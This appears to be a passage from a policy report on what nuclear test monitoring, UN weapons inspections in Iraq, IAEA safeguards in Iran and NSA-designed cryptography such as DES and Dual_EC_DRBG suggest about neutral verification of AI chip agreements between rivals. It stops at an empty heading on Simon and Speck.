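A seismic recording shows how the ground moved at a station, but someone has to interpret it to determine the cause. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong compression waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In most earthquakes, two masses of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. A high ratio of compression to shear therefore suggests an explosion. But earthquakes send out energy unevenly, so from some directions an earthquake can look like an explosion.

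The treaty leaves the final judgement about an event to its member states. A government can accept the CTBTO's data without committing to the CTBTO's or Washington's conclusions, and its own seismologists can analyse the same data. For a rival state, this is easier to accept than a system in which someone else both collects the evidence and judges it.

During the treaty negotiations, China objected to letting states request inspections on the strength of their own intelligence, because this favoured countries with better satellites and sensors and other countries could not easily check the evidence. It wanted the evidence to come from the international network. Under the compromise, a state may support its request with technical information it has gathered lawfully, but more than a simple majority of the treaty's Executive Council must approve the inspection. The council will not exist until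 the treaty enters into force.

Even the neutral network was slow to reach China, where the CTBTO certified its first station only about twenty years after Beijing signed the treaty. According to Fine Day Radio, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that Beijing had refused to allow seismic equipment as close to its test site as Washington allows near its own in Nevada. This is an accuser's account of a negotiation, but if it is accurate, China accepted the system while making it less sensitive to events on its own territory.

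### The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Geneva disarmament conference that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said China had hidden the tests by *decoupling*, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock.

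The same day, the CTBTO replied that its network had detected no event on that date "consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. It added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

Eleven days later Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had measured a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away at Lop Nur, China's test site. The station, PS23, belongs to the CTBTO's network. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

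The CTBTO then said in a second statement that its system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at 09:18 universal time, both far below the 500-tonne level. It said it could not assess their cause with confidence "with this data alone".

Taken alone, the first statement sounded like a denial of the American claim. The second showed that the network had recorded something at the alleged time, but that the organisation could not say what it was. The neutral system therefore neither confirmed nor refuted its originator's accusation, but it did contradict Yeaw's level of confidence. The network also gave two locations about 60 km apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion, though locations for signals this weak may be far off.

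Independent seismologists took a similar view. NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found that the event had strong compression waves, as an explosion would. But the signal was weak and was recorded at only one good station. NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that "we can't really confirm or deny" a test (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

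One reason for his caution is that it is hard to locate an event from one station. Compression waves travel faster than shear waves, so the delay *t* between their arrivals gives the distance *d*:

*d* = *t* × (*v*₁ × *v*₂) / (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the two waves. At 8 and 4.5 km per second, each second of delay adds about 10 km to the estimated distance, and an event 720 km away produces a delay of about 70 seconds. The start of a faint shear wave is easy to misread by a second or two, which changes the estimate by 10 or 20 km. Seismologists can catch such mistakes by using several stations.

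Kitov reprocessed the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020, knowing the alleged date of the test but not the hour. He compared them with the waveforms of past events in the region, a technique that can detect signals about ten times weaker than routine methods can. He found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June, and their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry. Software had picked them out, and no analyst had yet reviewed them. The CTBTO's official bulletin listed only one event in his search area that day, of magnitude 3.87, which he judged too strong to be the alleged test. He estimates that the bulletin is reasonably complete in that part of Asia down to about magnitude 4. An event of magnitude 2.75 produces waves about 18 times smaller than one of magnitude 4, so its absence from the bulletin is weak evidence that no test took place.

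Satellite pictures did not settle the matter either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

Decoupling makes the American claim hard to disprove. In a salt dome, a cavity has cut the apparent yield of a test by a factor of 70. In hard rock like that used for China's earlier tests, the factor is about 20 to 40, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies that Liang cites. A 300-tonne explosion in such rock would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. Kitov adds that a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres might hide a test of about a kiloton from seismometers, though radioactive gas could still escape through cracks. The United States has blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn what a muffled test looks like, Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

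Beijing called the accusation groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, as President Trump had promised in October 2025. In the published remarks, Chinese officials attacked the American conclusion and motive but did not dispute the recording from Kazakhstan. This is some evidence that rivals can share data while rejecting each other's interpretations, but the recording proved so little that China had little reason to dispute it.

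The treaty offers ways to resolve such a dispute. States could ask one another for explanations, and if the answers were unsatisfactory, international inspectors could visit the site. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in the Namibian desert. It was the third large exercise of its kind, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). But real inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force, and both the accuser and the accused are among the states preventing that. Floyd told Kommersant that the network will probably grow more sensitive but will never detect explosions with yields close to zero.

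More recently, American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories. According to a source in CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, the idea first came from the Chinese side, and Washington would be open to discussing visits to test sites. China still refuses to discuss limits on its arsenal, but Beijing seems more willing to consider an exchange that lets it visit American sites too.

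### Watching without the power to stop

The station in Kazakhstan can record a Chinese nuclear test, but nobody can use it to prevent the test or disable a warhead. China therefore did not have to fear a kill switch when it joined the system. Staying out would have given it little chance of hiding a large test, because foreign stations would have detected it anyway. Signing gave China access to everyone else's data, which are also useful for tsunami warnings and earthquake research.

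A chip mechanism sits inside the machine it monitors, where a flaw or a later update could affect the owner's work. An operating licence is the least like a seismometer. A location check is more like one, but the government or company that receives the result may also control the supply of chips. The CTBTO, by contrast, does not supply bombs or reactors, so it cannot withhold them from a state that fails to persuade it. A location check run for two rivals would be more like the seismic network if both received the raw timings and the body collecting them had no say over who could buy chips.

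## UN weapons inspection in Iraq and its use for intelligence

Weapons inspectors walk through factories, question engineers and install cameras, so they learn far more than a seismic station, which records little besides ground motion. A state that admits them has to worry about who else will learn what they see. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to admit inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which answered to the UN Security Council and so looked like a neutral certifier. In January 1999 the US government confirmed that it had intercepted Iraqi communications while helping UNSCOM. Two months later a newspaper alleged that American agents had also hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment.

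### Borrowed staff and borrowed cameras

The Security Council established UNSCOM under Resolution 687, which Iraq accepted with the ceasefire in April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range of more than 150 km. UNSCOM oversaw this disarmament, and the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. In return, Iraq could hope for an end to economic sanctions.

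The United Nations' *Report of the First Panel* (1999) credits the inspectors with accounting for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported, and with supervising or certifying the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. They also uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had concealed until 1995.

UNSCOM had to keep watching factories after its teams left, because Iraq could have restarted production. In April 1993 it asked the US State Department for equipment to monitor two rocket test stands. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, delivered two video systems within two weeks, according to *The development of a monitoring system for use in Iraq*. The monitoring later covered more than 300 sites. At suspected chemical and biological plants, it included 30 cameras at seven sites and 23 air samplers at 15 sites, according to Nextgov's *Iraq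 foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000). Sensors beside the cameras detected tampering.

At first the cameras recorded onto tape, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect it. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, which let inspectors watch distant factories in near real time.

UNSCOM depended on governments for people as well as hardware. Most of its staff were on loan from national governments, which continued to pay them, according to the United Nations (2000) plan for its successor. This made sense because few people outside government service can recognise a nerve-gas plant, but it meant that the inspectors worked for their own governments as well as for UNSCOM.

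### What Washington confirmed and what newspapers alleged

Accounts of spying through UNSCOM often merge two eavesdropping operations, for which the evidence is very different.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about one eavesdropping operation. Iraq's security services used coded radio messages to coordinate the hiding of weapons, and to intercept them the inspectors first carried scanners from Israeli intelligence around the country in backpacks, according to Time. American equipment later replaced the scanners. The Clinton administration confirmed in January 1999 that it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The United States passed on the intercepted information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials described the rest as a by-product, because the units hiding the weapons also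 guarded Saddam Hussein.

Newspapers also reported that the intercepts had helped Washington choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. Officials did not confirm this, and they denied working with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, said it had never spied for anybody. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, told the Boston Globe that Washington had taken over the operation and given UNSCOM nothing in return, which Butler also denied.

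The other operation is alleged. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources and classified documents, that American technicians had built hidden antennas into the relay stations that carried the camera pictures. The antennas reportedly intercepted microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which had little to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM supposedly did not know about the operation. The State Department's spokesman would neither confirm nor deny the story.

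Rolf Ekeus, who chaired UNSCOM when the relays were installed, did not believe they had a hidden function. He said Iraqi counter-intelligence kept taking the stations apart and would have noticed a part that did not belong. This is a serious objection because it rests on how the equipment was actually handled. If he was right, Iraq's access to the hardware protected it fairly well. But if Gellman's sources were right, a hostile and motivated government repeatedly dismantled the equipment without finding the added function, and a certifier who opens a few sample chips should be cautious about what that proves.

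Gellman's account also gives the officials' reasoning. They had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and thought it worth taking, because the intelligence was valuable and discovery unlikely. In other words, a government will exploit an inspectorate when

*B* > *p* × *C*

where *B* is the value of the intelligence to that government, *p* is the chance of discovery and *C* is the harm it expects to suffer if discovered. Much of the harm would fall on the UN and on future inspections elsewhere, so a government that counts only its own losses will take the risk too readily. An inspectorate can do little about *B*, but it can raise *p* by having its own engineers specify, open and repair the equipment.

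According to Gellman, the relay system's designer was an American military intelligence operative who made repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq and told UNSCOM little about them. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed with the designer and was eventually recalled by the US government. On this account, UNSCOM did not control its equipment after installation, and the US government could withdraw a senior official it had lent to UNSCOM.

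The chance of discovery may also have been higher than the officials thought. UNSCOM's technicians reportedly noticed unexplained bursts of radio traffic whenever American spy planes passed overhead. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed coded transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans were probably eavesdropping from the UN's Baghdad headquarters.

The spokesman, James Rubin, said the case set no precedent because Iraq had inspections forced on it, while other arms control arrangements are voluntary. But that difference makes the episode more worrying for an AI agreement, because a state that has volunteered for inspection can withdraw its consent when it suspects spying.

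### The rules for UNMOVIC

Iraq had stopped cooperating well before the newspaper reports. It banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring that October, and the inspectors left in mid-December, just before American and British forces bombed the country. The reports made UNSCOM's return much less likely. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended a stricter monitoring system run by people with a clearer UN identity, although 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA.

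On 17 December 1999 the Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA, became its chairman. His plan changed most of the arrangements that had let governments into UNSCOM:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments, which paid them | Mostly UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government |
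| Government intelligence | Many ways in, by Blix's impression | The chairman and one office receive it, and UNMOVIC gives none in return |
| Equipment | Governments supplied some of it, including early American video systems | A UN division obtains, installs and maintains it |

New inspectors took courses in weapons technology, monitoring, national sensitivities and how to handle confrontations. A small share of Iraq's oil sales funded UNMOVIC, according to its *Basic facts*, so no government could threaten to cut off its contribution. A panel of outside commissioners advised the chairman.

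UNMOVIC still needed help from governments. It continued to receive American satellite pictures, and in a later progress report the United Nations (2000) thanked France for providing facilities and staff for safety training. The plan also let the chairman accept unpaid experts in special circumstances. But UNMOVIC now decided which help to take and supervised the people who used it.

### Can inspectors manage without spies?

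One objection to strict independence is that an inspectorate cut off from intelligence agencies will see only what its host wants it to see. Iraq's conduct supports this objection, since it hid a biological weapons programme for four years, and UNSCOM turned to eavesdropping because it faced organised deception.

In *Anticipating Inspections*, an interview with Scoblic and Rice, Blix said that defectors go to governments, not to UNMOVIC's headquarters. He thought almost as much false information was circulating as true, so he wanted a professional to assess what UNMOVIC received. An agency that supplied a tip would decide whether inspectors could act on it. Blix would remove anyone he found was also working for another agency.

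This arrangement depends on separating what governments tell inspectors from what inspectors tell governments, but the separation can't be complete. Blix conceded that UNMOVIC might have to tell an intelligence agency what it was interested in, which would reveal something about its investigation. Agencies also choose which tips to give, so they can influence where inspectors look without placing anyone on the team.

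An inspectorate with a one-way rule is still much better than one that gets no tips or has a foreign agency inside it, and the rule would also suit AI inspections. An inspectorate could monitor declared data centres with its own instruments, but it would probably learn of an undeclared one from someone else's satellites or informants. It could then send its own people to look without giving the government that supplied the tip any data from other sites. If the tips came only from Washington, however, Beijing would see inspectors searching mostly in China, so the inspectorate would need to accept Chinese tips about American sites on the same terms.

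### Did the reforms win acceptance?

The Council approved Resolution 1284 by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. According to RFE/RL, France had wanted an inspection system that did not rely on officials lent by governments. The resolution largely provided one, but France abstained, objecting that the terms for suspending sanctions were ambiguous.

According to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999), China's delegate spoke of "the infamous UNSCOM" and demanded absolute Council control over its successor. He complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council and had withdrawn from Iraq without asking it. In that summary, neither he nor his Russian colleague mentioned eavesdropping. Malaysia thought UNSCOM would still have been at work if its chairman's last report had not triggered the bombing. These governments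 were at least as concerned about the consequences of an inspector's findings as about who paid the inspector.

They later treated UNMOVIC more favourably. In April 2000 the Council approved Blix's plan for the commission. Russia had reservations and said it would judge the commission by its work, but Blix said that no Council member disputed the inspectors' right to immediate and unrestricted access. The reforms seem to have made UNMOVIC acceptable to these governments, though they continued to argue about sanctions.

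Iraq refused to accept UNMOVIC, although Resolution 1284 offered to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time once Iraq had cooperated for 120 days. In June 2000 Blix said Iraq was probably watching to see whether UNMOVIC would be a true international body, but he thought it might care even more about sanctions and the continuing American and British air strikes. He hoped Baghdad would become more receptive to the commission by the end of that autumn, but Iraq kept refusing for nearly two more years.

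Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, four days after President George W. Bush challenged the UN General Assembly to enforce its resolutions. That November the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which threatened "serious consequences". UNMOVIC began work in Iraq before the end of the month. Two months later it had more than 100 inspectors in the country and had carried out hundreds of inspections with prompt access to sites.

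The timing strongly suggests that Iraq agreed to inspections in September 2002 because it was threatened with invasion. UNMOVIC's rules had been public since April 2000, so they cannot explain the change. The reforms may have helped indirectly by uniting the Council. China, France and Russia had abstained in 1999 and voted in 2002 to send the new inspectors in, which left Iraq with less support. But Iraq's consent is poor evidence that a rival will trust a well-designed certifier, because a government that feared invasion would probably have accepted a badly designed one too.

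Although Iraq had admitted the inspectors, the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, while UNMOVIC was still asking for more time, and overthrew the government. American search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

Blix said he had modelled UNMOVIC's handling of intelligence on his practice at the IAEA, which also had agreements to keep inspected states' information confidential. The IAEA therefore already had several of the protections that UNSCOM lacked. Iran has accepted IAEA safeguards since the 1970s but now distrusts the agency despite those protections.

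In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear plants. The following month Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. Both campaigns followed IAEA findings about Iran, and Tehran accuses the attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This sequence does not show that the agency colluded, because an attacker can use even an accurate finding as a justification.

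Iran's complaints became more specific in November 2026, when its deputy foreign minister said the agency's request to visit the damaged plants was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Tehran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear work, saying it could tempt inspectors to gather intelligence for Washington. Iran did not name any inspector who had done so.

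The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied in a letter that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the agency said it was ready to return at short notice and proposed gradual technical steps. Iran answered that monitoring could not resume while President Trump was threatening further attacks.

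Grossi's promise covers his own staff, but the agency also reports to its member states, which include the United States. Its November report was confidential, but two news agencies had seen it by the day the agency sent it to members.

Iran may also have something to hide. The IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which it says is enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but has kept them out of the bombed plants and a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, so inspecting it reveals little of use to an attacker or an investigator. Iran would make the same choice whether it was protecting its remaining plants from attack or concealing material for a bomb.

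The damaged plants are hard to deal with because even an honest inspection would be useful to an attacker. A report that machines had survived underground would show Washington where to strike next, even if every inspector was loyal to the agency and used its instruments. Better staffing rules cannot prevent that, though narrower reports might help. For instance, the agency could confirm that it had accounted for the uranium without telling its members which tunnel held it, but the members would then have to take more on trust.

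A body checking AI chips would face the same trade-off. The test-ban network can share its seismic recordings with everyone because they reveal little, but raw location data from chips could show a rival where a country's most valuable data centres are. Before the first inspection, the governments would have to agree whether each receives the data or only a statement that the other's chips are where it declared them to be.

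## Cryptography designed by the US National Security Agency

According to Gellman, the officials who hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations thought the intelligence was worth the risk to arms control. The US National Security Agency (NSA) constantly has to weigh spying against protection, because it both intercepts foreign communications and helps secure American ones. A cipher that nobody can break helps secure communications but obstructs interception. Anyone who adopts an NSA design therefore has to work out whether the agency made it to protect communications or to intercept them.

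Since the 1970s the agency has designed or helped design several tools for civilian use. Users around the world adopted some and refused others. Their shared origin alone cannot explain the difference.

| Design | What it does | What outsiders could examine | What the US government kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES (1977) | Encrypts data | The algorithm, but not the reasons for its tables | Knowledge of a secret method of attack | Worldwide use until it became obsolete |
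| Clipper (1993) | Encrypts phone calls | Five invited experts saw the secret cipher | Decryption keys | Hardly any buyers |
| SELinux (2000) | Limits what each program on a computer may do | All the source code | Nothing | Part of Linux since 2003 |
| SHA-2 (2002) | Makes a short fingerprint of a file | The algorithm and the source of its constants | Nothing known | Worldwide use |
| Dual_EC_DRBG (2006) | Generates random numbers | The algorithm, but not the source of its constants | Possibly a number that predicts the output | Withdrawn in 2014 |
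| Simon and Speck (2013) | Encrypt data on very small devices | The algorithms, but little of the reasoning | Possibly unpublished analysis | Dropped from one international standard, included in two others |

### DES and its unexplained tables

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm, but neither the government nor IBM explained its eight central tables, called S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four. The NSA had advised IBM on the design, and many people suspected that the tables hid a trapdoor.

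Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally gave the reasons. He had helped to design the tables, and he wrote that IBM had built them to resist an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference through the cipher. DES mixes the key *k* into a message by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. When the attacker compares two messages *a* and *b*, the key cancels out:

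(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker then knows the difference going into a table without knowing the key. If that difference usually produces the same difference coming out, he can trace it through all 16 rounds of the cipher and work back to the key. IBM's rule was that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference. A guess about one table therefore succeeds at most a quarter of the time, and a guess about a path through *n* tables succeeds with a probability of roughly

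*p* ≤ (1/4)ⁿ

A path through ten tables succeeds less than once in a million attempts. IBM also arranged the connections between rounds so that any path would pass through at least 1.6 tables per round on average.

The public learned of the attack only around 1990, when the Israeli researchers Biham and Shamir published it. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed how to break a version of DES cut down to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full version was much harder to break. Biham and Shamir later estimated that an attacker would need the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. Coppersmith wrote that IBM had known of the method by 1974 and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing it would have taken away an advantage the United States had over other countries.

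The secret benefited users in this case, but no outsider could have known that in 1977, and Coppersmith was defending his own work. Biham and Shamir's evidence is more credible because they had no part in the design and found that the tables resisted their attack.

The NSA's influence on the key, however, weakened DES. The agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56, according to a history of DES in SolarSPELL, a digital library hosted at Arizona State University. A 56-bit key has 1/256 as many possible values as a 64-bit one. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days by trying possible keys one after another. Because the published specification gave the key's length, critics could complain about this weakness from the start. It took until 1990 to clear up the other suspected weakness.

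Banks around the world used DES because they needed a common cipher and had few others to choose from. The Soviet Union issued its own national standard in 1989.

### SHA-2 and SELinux

SHA-2 is a family of hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Web browsers rely on it to check that a site is genuine. The NSA designed SHA-2 and, as with DES, never published a full account of its reasoning, but it did say where the constants came from. The most widely used version, SHA-256, has 64 constants, taken from the first binary digits after the point in the cube roots of the first 64 primes. Anyone can recompute them, and a designer who wanted to plant a weakness could not easily have found one in those cube roots.

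SHA-2 also benefited from an attack on its predecessor, SHA-1, which the NSA had also designed. In 2005 the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun and two colleagues, using only the published specification, found a way to break SHA-1 faster than by brute force. Users moved to SHA-2, which cryptographers have examined for more than twenty years without finding a practical attack.

SELinux is software that limits what each program may read or change, so that an intruder who takes over one program cannot easily take over the whole machine. The NSA released its source code in December 2000 and asked the developers of Linux, a free operating system, to include it. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, wanted a general framework that would also accept competing security systems. Developers built that framework, and SELinux joined Linux in 2003 as one option among several. Google later built SELinux into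 Android, so Android phones from Chinese manufacturers run code that began at the NSA.

That is rare evidence of people in a rival country accepting something the NSA made. They gave up very little, because anyone who builds a Linux system can read SELinux, rewrite it, switch it off or leave it out, and the NSA cannot stop them. The owner of an AI chip lacks this freedom because nobody can build a processor at home from its published design.

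### The Clipper chip

The White House announced Clipper in April 1993 as a chip for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy split into two halves, with a different federal agency holding each half. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in.

The cipher inside, called Skipjack, was secret, so the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it. They reported finding no significant weakness, but few of the critics had been asking about the cipher's strength. The White House had already announced how the government could decrypt the calls, and a sound cipher did not change who held the keys. Splitting the keys did little for a foreign buyer either, because agencies of the same government held both halves.

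In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could also evade the system. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip to investigators, and only a 16-bit checksum protected the block from forgery. With only 65,536 possible checksums, a user could try random blocks until the other phone accepted one, and then make an encrypted call that the government could not decode. Hardly anyone apart from the government bought the phones, and the project had ended by the time the NSA published Skipjack in 1998.

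### Dual_EC_DRBG: two points and the number between them

Encryption depends on secret random numbers. Computers collect a little randomness from physical events and use a generator to stretch it into a long stream. The generator keeps an internal *state*, a secret number that it updates each time it produces output. Anyone who learns the state can predict all later output. A web server sends some of the generator's output unencrypted when it sets up a secure connection, and may then use the next numbers as secret keys.

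Dual_EC_DRBG, usually called Dual EC, works with points on an elliptic curve. These points satisfy an equation, and there is a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Writing *sP* means adding the point *P* to itself *s* times. A computer can calculate *sP* quickly from *s* and *P*, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *P* and *sP*. The standard supplied two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. If *x*( ) stands for the first coordinate of a point and the state is *s*₁, the generator calculates

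output: *r*₁ = *x*(*s*₁*Q*)

next state: *s*₂ = *x*(*s*₁*P*)

Both steps look safe, because seeing *r*₁ does not reveal *s*₁. But suppose that someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out the attack:

1. The attacker sees *r*₁ and uses the curve's equation to find the point it came from, *R* = *s*₁*Q*. (There are two mirror-image candidates, and either will do.)
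2. He multiplies by *d*, which gives *dR* = *d* × *s*₁*Q* = *s*₁ × *dQ* = *s*₁*P*.
3. The first coordinate of that point is *s*₂, the next state. He can now run the generator himself and produce every later number.

Ordinary numbers show why the second step works. Let *Q* be 5 and *d* be 3, so that *P* is 15, and let the state *s*₁ be 7. Then *s*₁*Q* is 35, and multiplying it by *d* gives 105, which equals 7 × 15, or *s*₁*P*. Here anyone could find the 7 by dividing 35 by 5, but nobody knows how to do that division on the curve, so *d* is the only practical way to get from *s*₁*Q* to *s*₁*P*.

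The generator also drops 16 of the 256 bits before releasing each number. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains that this barely slows the attacker, who has at most 65,536 possibilities to try and can check each one against the next output.

A suitable *d* exists for every pair of points on these curves, including pairs chosen honestly. A mathematician could therefore prove from the published standard that a master key existed, but not whether anyone had it. To learn that, she would have to know how the designer chose *Q*. A designer who picked a random number *e* and set *Q* = *eP* could quickly calculate *d* from *e*, but one who derived *Q* by scrambling some public text would know no more about *d* than anyone else.

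### What NIST knew about Q

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued the standard in June 2006, did not design the generator. In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for "some random private key". He wrote that *Q* could have come from a public procedure instead, but the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not seen why this mattered. Bernstein and colleagues report that the NSA later said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

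Two employees of the Canadian firm Certicom had found the attack by January 2005, but it became public only in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described it at a conference. NIST kept the generator in its standard and said it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. It included instructions in the standard for users to make their own points, but advised against doing so and refused government certification to any product that used such points. Kelsey said that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever made their own.

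Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for others to choose different points. This is hard to reconcile with the certification rule, because a company that chose different points could not have sold its product to the government.

In September 2013 The New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything.

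Nobody outside the agency has produced *d*, and Project Bullrun does not claim to settle whether the designers meant to build a back door. The evidence that they did is strong but circumstantial. To test how much damage an attacker who had *d* could do, researchers replaced the points in several commercial products with their own, for which they knew *d*. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they recovered the internal state of one RSA product in under three seconds. The harder of two attacks on Microsoft's product took about three hours.

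Neither neutral bodies nor the government's testing programme had caught the problem. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was preparing its own standard for random numbers, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005. The testing programme certified a version of the open-source library OpenSSL whose self-test failed whenever it was set to use Dual EC.

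Outsiders can also gain control of a master key of this kind. Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own *Q*. In 2012 an intruder replaced that *Q* with another, and the company did not disclose the tampering until December 2015. Whoever held the secret number behind the new *Q* could decrypt customers' private traffic. Nvidia's security chief raised the same risk when he objected to kill switches in 2025.

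### Remedies after Dual EC

The simplest remedy is to derive constants by a public procedure, as the NSA had done with the cube roots in SHA-2. For Dual EC, it could have hashed a published phrase and converted the result into *Q*.

A public procedure helps less if the designer can choose among many. Bernstein (2016), in *Standardization for the black hat*, pointed his audience to a mock manual for manipulating the curves in cryptographic standards. Suppose the designer alone knows of a weakness that affects one set of constants in a million. He could try the cube roots of primes, then the square roots, then the digits of π, each with several hash functions and several ways of arranging the result. After *N* attempts, his chance of finding a weak set is

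1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ

or about 63% when *N* is a million. He would then publish that one procedure and describe it as natural.

Two rivals could close this gap by choosing the constants together. Each would pick a random number in secret and publish its hash, committing to the number without revealing it. Both would then disclose their numbers and derive the constants from a hash of the two. Neither could steer the result, since neither would know the other's number when it chose its own. A chip for verifying AI agreements would contain constants of this kind, and generating them this way would take little effort.

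An open competition takes the design away from the agency. NIST used one to replace DES. It invited ciphers from around the world in 1997, announced 15 acceptable entries in August 1998 and gave competitors and the public about two years to attack them. Entrants had to explain their design choices. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The US government approved AES for its own top-secret information in 2003, which was better evidence of the NSA's opinion than a statement would have been. NIST still works this way. In May 2026 it moved nine of the original 40 candidates for new digital signatures into a third round that should last about two years, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Advances 9 PQC Algorithms for Third Review*.

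NIST also submitted to outside review. In 2014, the year it withdrew Dual EC, a panel that included the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Bart Preneel examined how it made standards. The panel urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. Kelsey's drafts show why NIST needed them, since in a passage on the mathematics behind Dual EC he had asked for help from someone who understood it, possibly "one of the NSA guys". The review made NIST more independent of the NSA, but NIST is still a US government agency, so it cannot be a neutral certifier for China.

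### Simon and Speck at ISO

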